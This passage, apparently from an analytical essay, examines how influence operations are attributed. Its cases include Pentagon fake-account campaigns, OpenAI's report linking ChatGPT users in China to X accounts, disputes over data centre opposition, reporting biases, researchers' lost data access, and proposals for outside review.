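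Graphika and Stanford named no organisation. One of the researchers later wrote in Lawfare that there were few clues to who was behind the accounts. *The Washington Post* then reported that Facebook and Twitter had previously contacted the Pentagon about fake accounts they believed were linked to the military. The platforms therefore had a fairly specific suspicion, but in August they told the public only which countries the accounts seemed to come from. The Pentagon began a review. Its spokesman, quoted in Malay Mail (2022), would neither confirm nor deny that the military was responsible.

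That November, Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) linked the network to "individuals associated with the US military". The wording is vague, but it is poor evidence of favouritism because Meta described the Chinese police link to Spamouflage in almost the same words nine months later. The report also referred readers to detailed research and threat indicators for the Chinese and Russian networks but not for the American one, which is better evidence of favouritism.

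Another American campaign, which began in 2020, took longer to be exposed. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) revealed that the military had used fake Filipino accounts to spread doubt about Chinese vaccines and medical aid. Task & Purpose reports that the campaign involved hundreds of accounts and that the Defense Department defended it after Reuters exposed it.

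Graphika and Stanford acknowledge that research on influence operations has focused overwhelmingly on authoritarian countries. Published counts therefore probably understate how common American operations are.

### When the investigator is the target

In "Tech and Tariffs", OpenAI attributed a campaign against itself. Beginning in late 2025, a group of X accounts claimed that somebody had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI connected them to users in China in several steps:

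1. ChatGPT users who were likely in China generated comments and cartoons about American tariffs and technology.
2. Likely fake X accounts posted this material.
3. The accounts complaining about ChatGPT repeatedly interacted with those X accounts. Some of them reposted a ChatGPT-written claim that US intelligence agencies were hacking mobile networks.
4. Accounts from both groups quoted the same tweet, by an unrelated verified user, within a few hours of each other.
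5. Every account that quoted the tweet seemed fake. All dated from late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted little, and X appears to have suspended them independently.

OpenAI's logs connect the ChatGPT users to the accounts that posted about tariffs, but not to the accounts that attacked OpenAI, because none of those appeared to have posted text from its models. OpenAI based that second link on public behaviour, which an outsider could have checked before the suspensions.

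One repost would prove almost nothing, but repeated interaction among new, nearly empty accounts is decent evidence of coordination. The suspensions suggest that X also found something wrong with them. However, a business that sells fake engagement might have rented the same accounts to two customers. The tariff posts could then have come from a Chinese client and the attack on OpenAI from somebody else, such as a competitor. OpenAI doesn't discuss this possibility. X could test it by checking whether the accounts that wrote the two kinds of posts shared devices, or whether only the accounts that reposted them did.

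OpenAI was more cautious about one account that had posted the same images of the Philippine president as "Nine-emdash Line". It said the overlap was insufficient to establish a connection but "reinforces the impression of a nexus". Readers can't tell from that phrase how much the overlap should raise the probability of a connection.

Outsiders also have to take OpenAI's word that the allegations were "entirely false", since only OpenAI can search its own systems for a breach. The accounts appear to be fake, but fake accounts can spread true claims. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that a breach at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, had exposed the names and email addresses of some customers of its developer platform. That is much less serious than the theft of chats, but it shows why outsiders need to confirm a company's assurances about its own security.

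### Does the foreign label discredit local opponents?

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the data centre debate. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing "convenient" for a company pushing for more construction, and argued that presenting opposition as partly foreign served its agenda. In Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), opponents of data centres similarly accused the whole industry of using China as a bogeyman.

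Bethany Allen, an expert on Chinese influence quoted in ChinaTalk's *Blaming China for Datacenter NIMBYism Is Cope*, wrote that reports like the Bitcoin Policy Institute's "delegitimize what are very obviously organic US movements". She compared such reports to China's portrayal of Hong Kong's protesters as American stooges. She was not writing about OpenAI's report, which is much more careful.

Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told reporters that the operation had not created the debate, which "existed already." That is a good reply to anyone who thinks OpenAI blamed China for the protests, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because OpenAI chose which case to publish and when.

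Richards makes a subtler criticism of Alethea, whose research *The New York Times* used in July for an article about foreign attempts to inflame the debate. He accepts the accounts and posts were real, but argues that most examples involved foreigners translating or reposting accurate American journalism, often for readers outside the United States, and that grouping these with fake accounts made ordinary news coverage look sinister. Alethea replied that foreign actors often don't need to invent anything and that it had not tried to measure impact. Yet it had warned that such activity could lead to "stalled permits" and "radicalized opposition", which are claims about impact.

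So far, the label does not seem to have weakened the opposition much. In University of Pennsylvania surveys, the share of Americans opposed to new data centres in their area rose by 12 percentage points between the February–March survey and August 2026, to 61%, while these accusations were circulating. O'Leary agreed to cut his project to a quarter of its original size after the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns. But the people he had named on television had to defend themselves against an accusation made without evidence.

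On China's side, the Chinese-language site 华侨网 rejected the report altogether. Its article *美国民众反对建数据中心，OpenAI竟泼脏水称：背后是中国捣鬼* (2026) accused OpenAI of relying only on some accounts' use of Chinese. That is wrong, because OpenAI also described work reports and showed matching posts. But readers can't fully check OpenAI's claims, because they can't inspect the prompts or the work reports.

### What counts by country measure

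An AI company's takedown reports cover only people who used its models, got caught and did something that the company chose to publish. Country totals can therefore be badly misleading, as this invented example shows:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 100 | 300 |
| Share using the company's model | 60% | 10% |
| Share of those users caught | 50% | 30% |
| Operations caught | 30 | 9 |

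Country B runs three times as many operations as Country A, but a reader of the company's reports would think Country A was more than three times as active.

These shares probably differ between real countries. Chinese operators can run good Chinese models on their own computers. Those who use ChatGPT anyway need a VPN, which gives OpenAI an extra reason to look at them, while an American contractor doing the same work would not need one. The operations that investigators see are also skewed in quality. ChinaTalk mocked the data centre cartoons but suggested that OpenAI had "probably caught one of the laziest subcontractors in the business". If so, we can learn little from the cartoons about what better subcontractors can do.

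What the companies choose to report also matters. According to a critique on the website of the National Education Policy Center, OpenAI's threat reporting highlights foreign propaganda and minimises the other harms its technology enables. Duplicate reporting further distorts the totals, and EU DisinfoLab says it has made foreign interference in Europe seem larger than it is.

### Who can check an attribution

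Published indicators are the easiest thing to check. Meta listed websites, petitions and Telegram channels for the Russian network in its November 2022 report, so researchers could look for shared owners and find sites that Meta had missed. EU DisinfoLab shares some of its supporting material, including its thresholds for attribution, only with approved professionals. Restricting technical details that operators could exploit is reasonable, but readers need the thresholds to know what an attribution means.

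Researchers also need data from the platforms, and they have lost access to much of it. Graphika and Stanford used CrowdTangle, a Meta tool, to see that some pages had quickly gained thousands of followers and then lost them, which suggested that the followers were fake. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Twitter had cut off the successor to Hamilton 68 in July 2023, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy.

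In Europe, by contrast, vetted researchers have been able to request non-public data from very large platforms since October 2025 under the EU's Digital Services Act. That December, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. But the law covers only research on risks in the EU, so it would do little for someone studying fake accounts in Utah.

A court can compel people to hand over their evidence. The suit against O'Leary is possible because he named particular people and organisations. Vaguer attributions are much harder to challenge. The Chicago lawyer could not complain about a list he didn't know he was on, and the Chinese company in "Data Center Bandwagon" cannot easily contest a report that does not name it. Naming nobody protects innocent people from being publicly accused by mistake, but it also makes the investigator's errors harder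 to correct.

The United States has meanwhile closed or cut back most of the public bodies that did this work:

- Stanford University wound down much of the Stanford Internet Observatory in 2024, after lawsuits and congressional investigations, though it denied closing it.
- The State Department's Global Engagement Center shut in December 2024, when Congress did not renew its mandate, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor in April 2025.
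- Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025.
- Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced in August 2025 that other offices would absorb the core work of the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

Supporters of these decisions argued that such bodies had encouraged platforms to suppress Americans' opinions, and Hamilton 68 made that complaint easier to believe. But when House Republicans asked the FBI about Chinese influence in June 2026, the agency had already lost its specialist task force. Some independent teams remain, including Linvill's at Clemson. Universities are especially useful when the suspect is the US government, which is unlikely to expose its own covert accounts.

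### Would reviews, red teams and predictions help?

An outside reviewer could read the private evidence before publication and confirm that the texts match, the dates are right and the report claims no more than the evidence supports. This can take little work. In the Hamilton 68 dispute, the Alliance could have let a trusted outsider check a random sample of ten accounts without publishing any names. If half of all the accounts belonged to ordinary people, the sample would have had about a 999 in 1,000 chance of including at least one of them.

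Choosing the reviewer is harder. Anthropic, Google, Meta and X have the right skills or data to review OpenAI's work on data centres, but they all need data centres too. Specialists also move between the same few organisations. Nimmo previously worked at Graphika and Meta, according to OpenAI. His colleague Albert Zhang came from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whose research on rare earths OpenAI cited as a parallel to "Tech and Tariffs". Their experience is a good reason to take the report seriously, but an independent reviewer should probably come from outside these organisations. The reviewer should also see cases that the company decided not to publish, because nobody can detect a bias in the selection from the published cases alone.

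A red team is a group whose job is to argue against the main conclusion. In "Tech and Tariffs", a red team could have developed the theory that a dealer rented the same accounts to two customers, and listed what X's records would show if that were true. But the exercise can become a ritual. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who played devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking than people who really disagreed. So a company would do better to recruit someone who doubts the attribution, if it has such a person, and to publish their best objection next to the finding.

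Investigators whose predictions are scored could improve their scores by predicting only easy things, so an outsider should choose some of the questions. In June, an outsider could have asked OpenAI how likely it was that the accounts attacking the company shared devices with the accounts posting about tariffs. To score the prediction, X would have needed only to say whether they did, without handing over any user's data.
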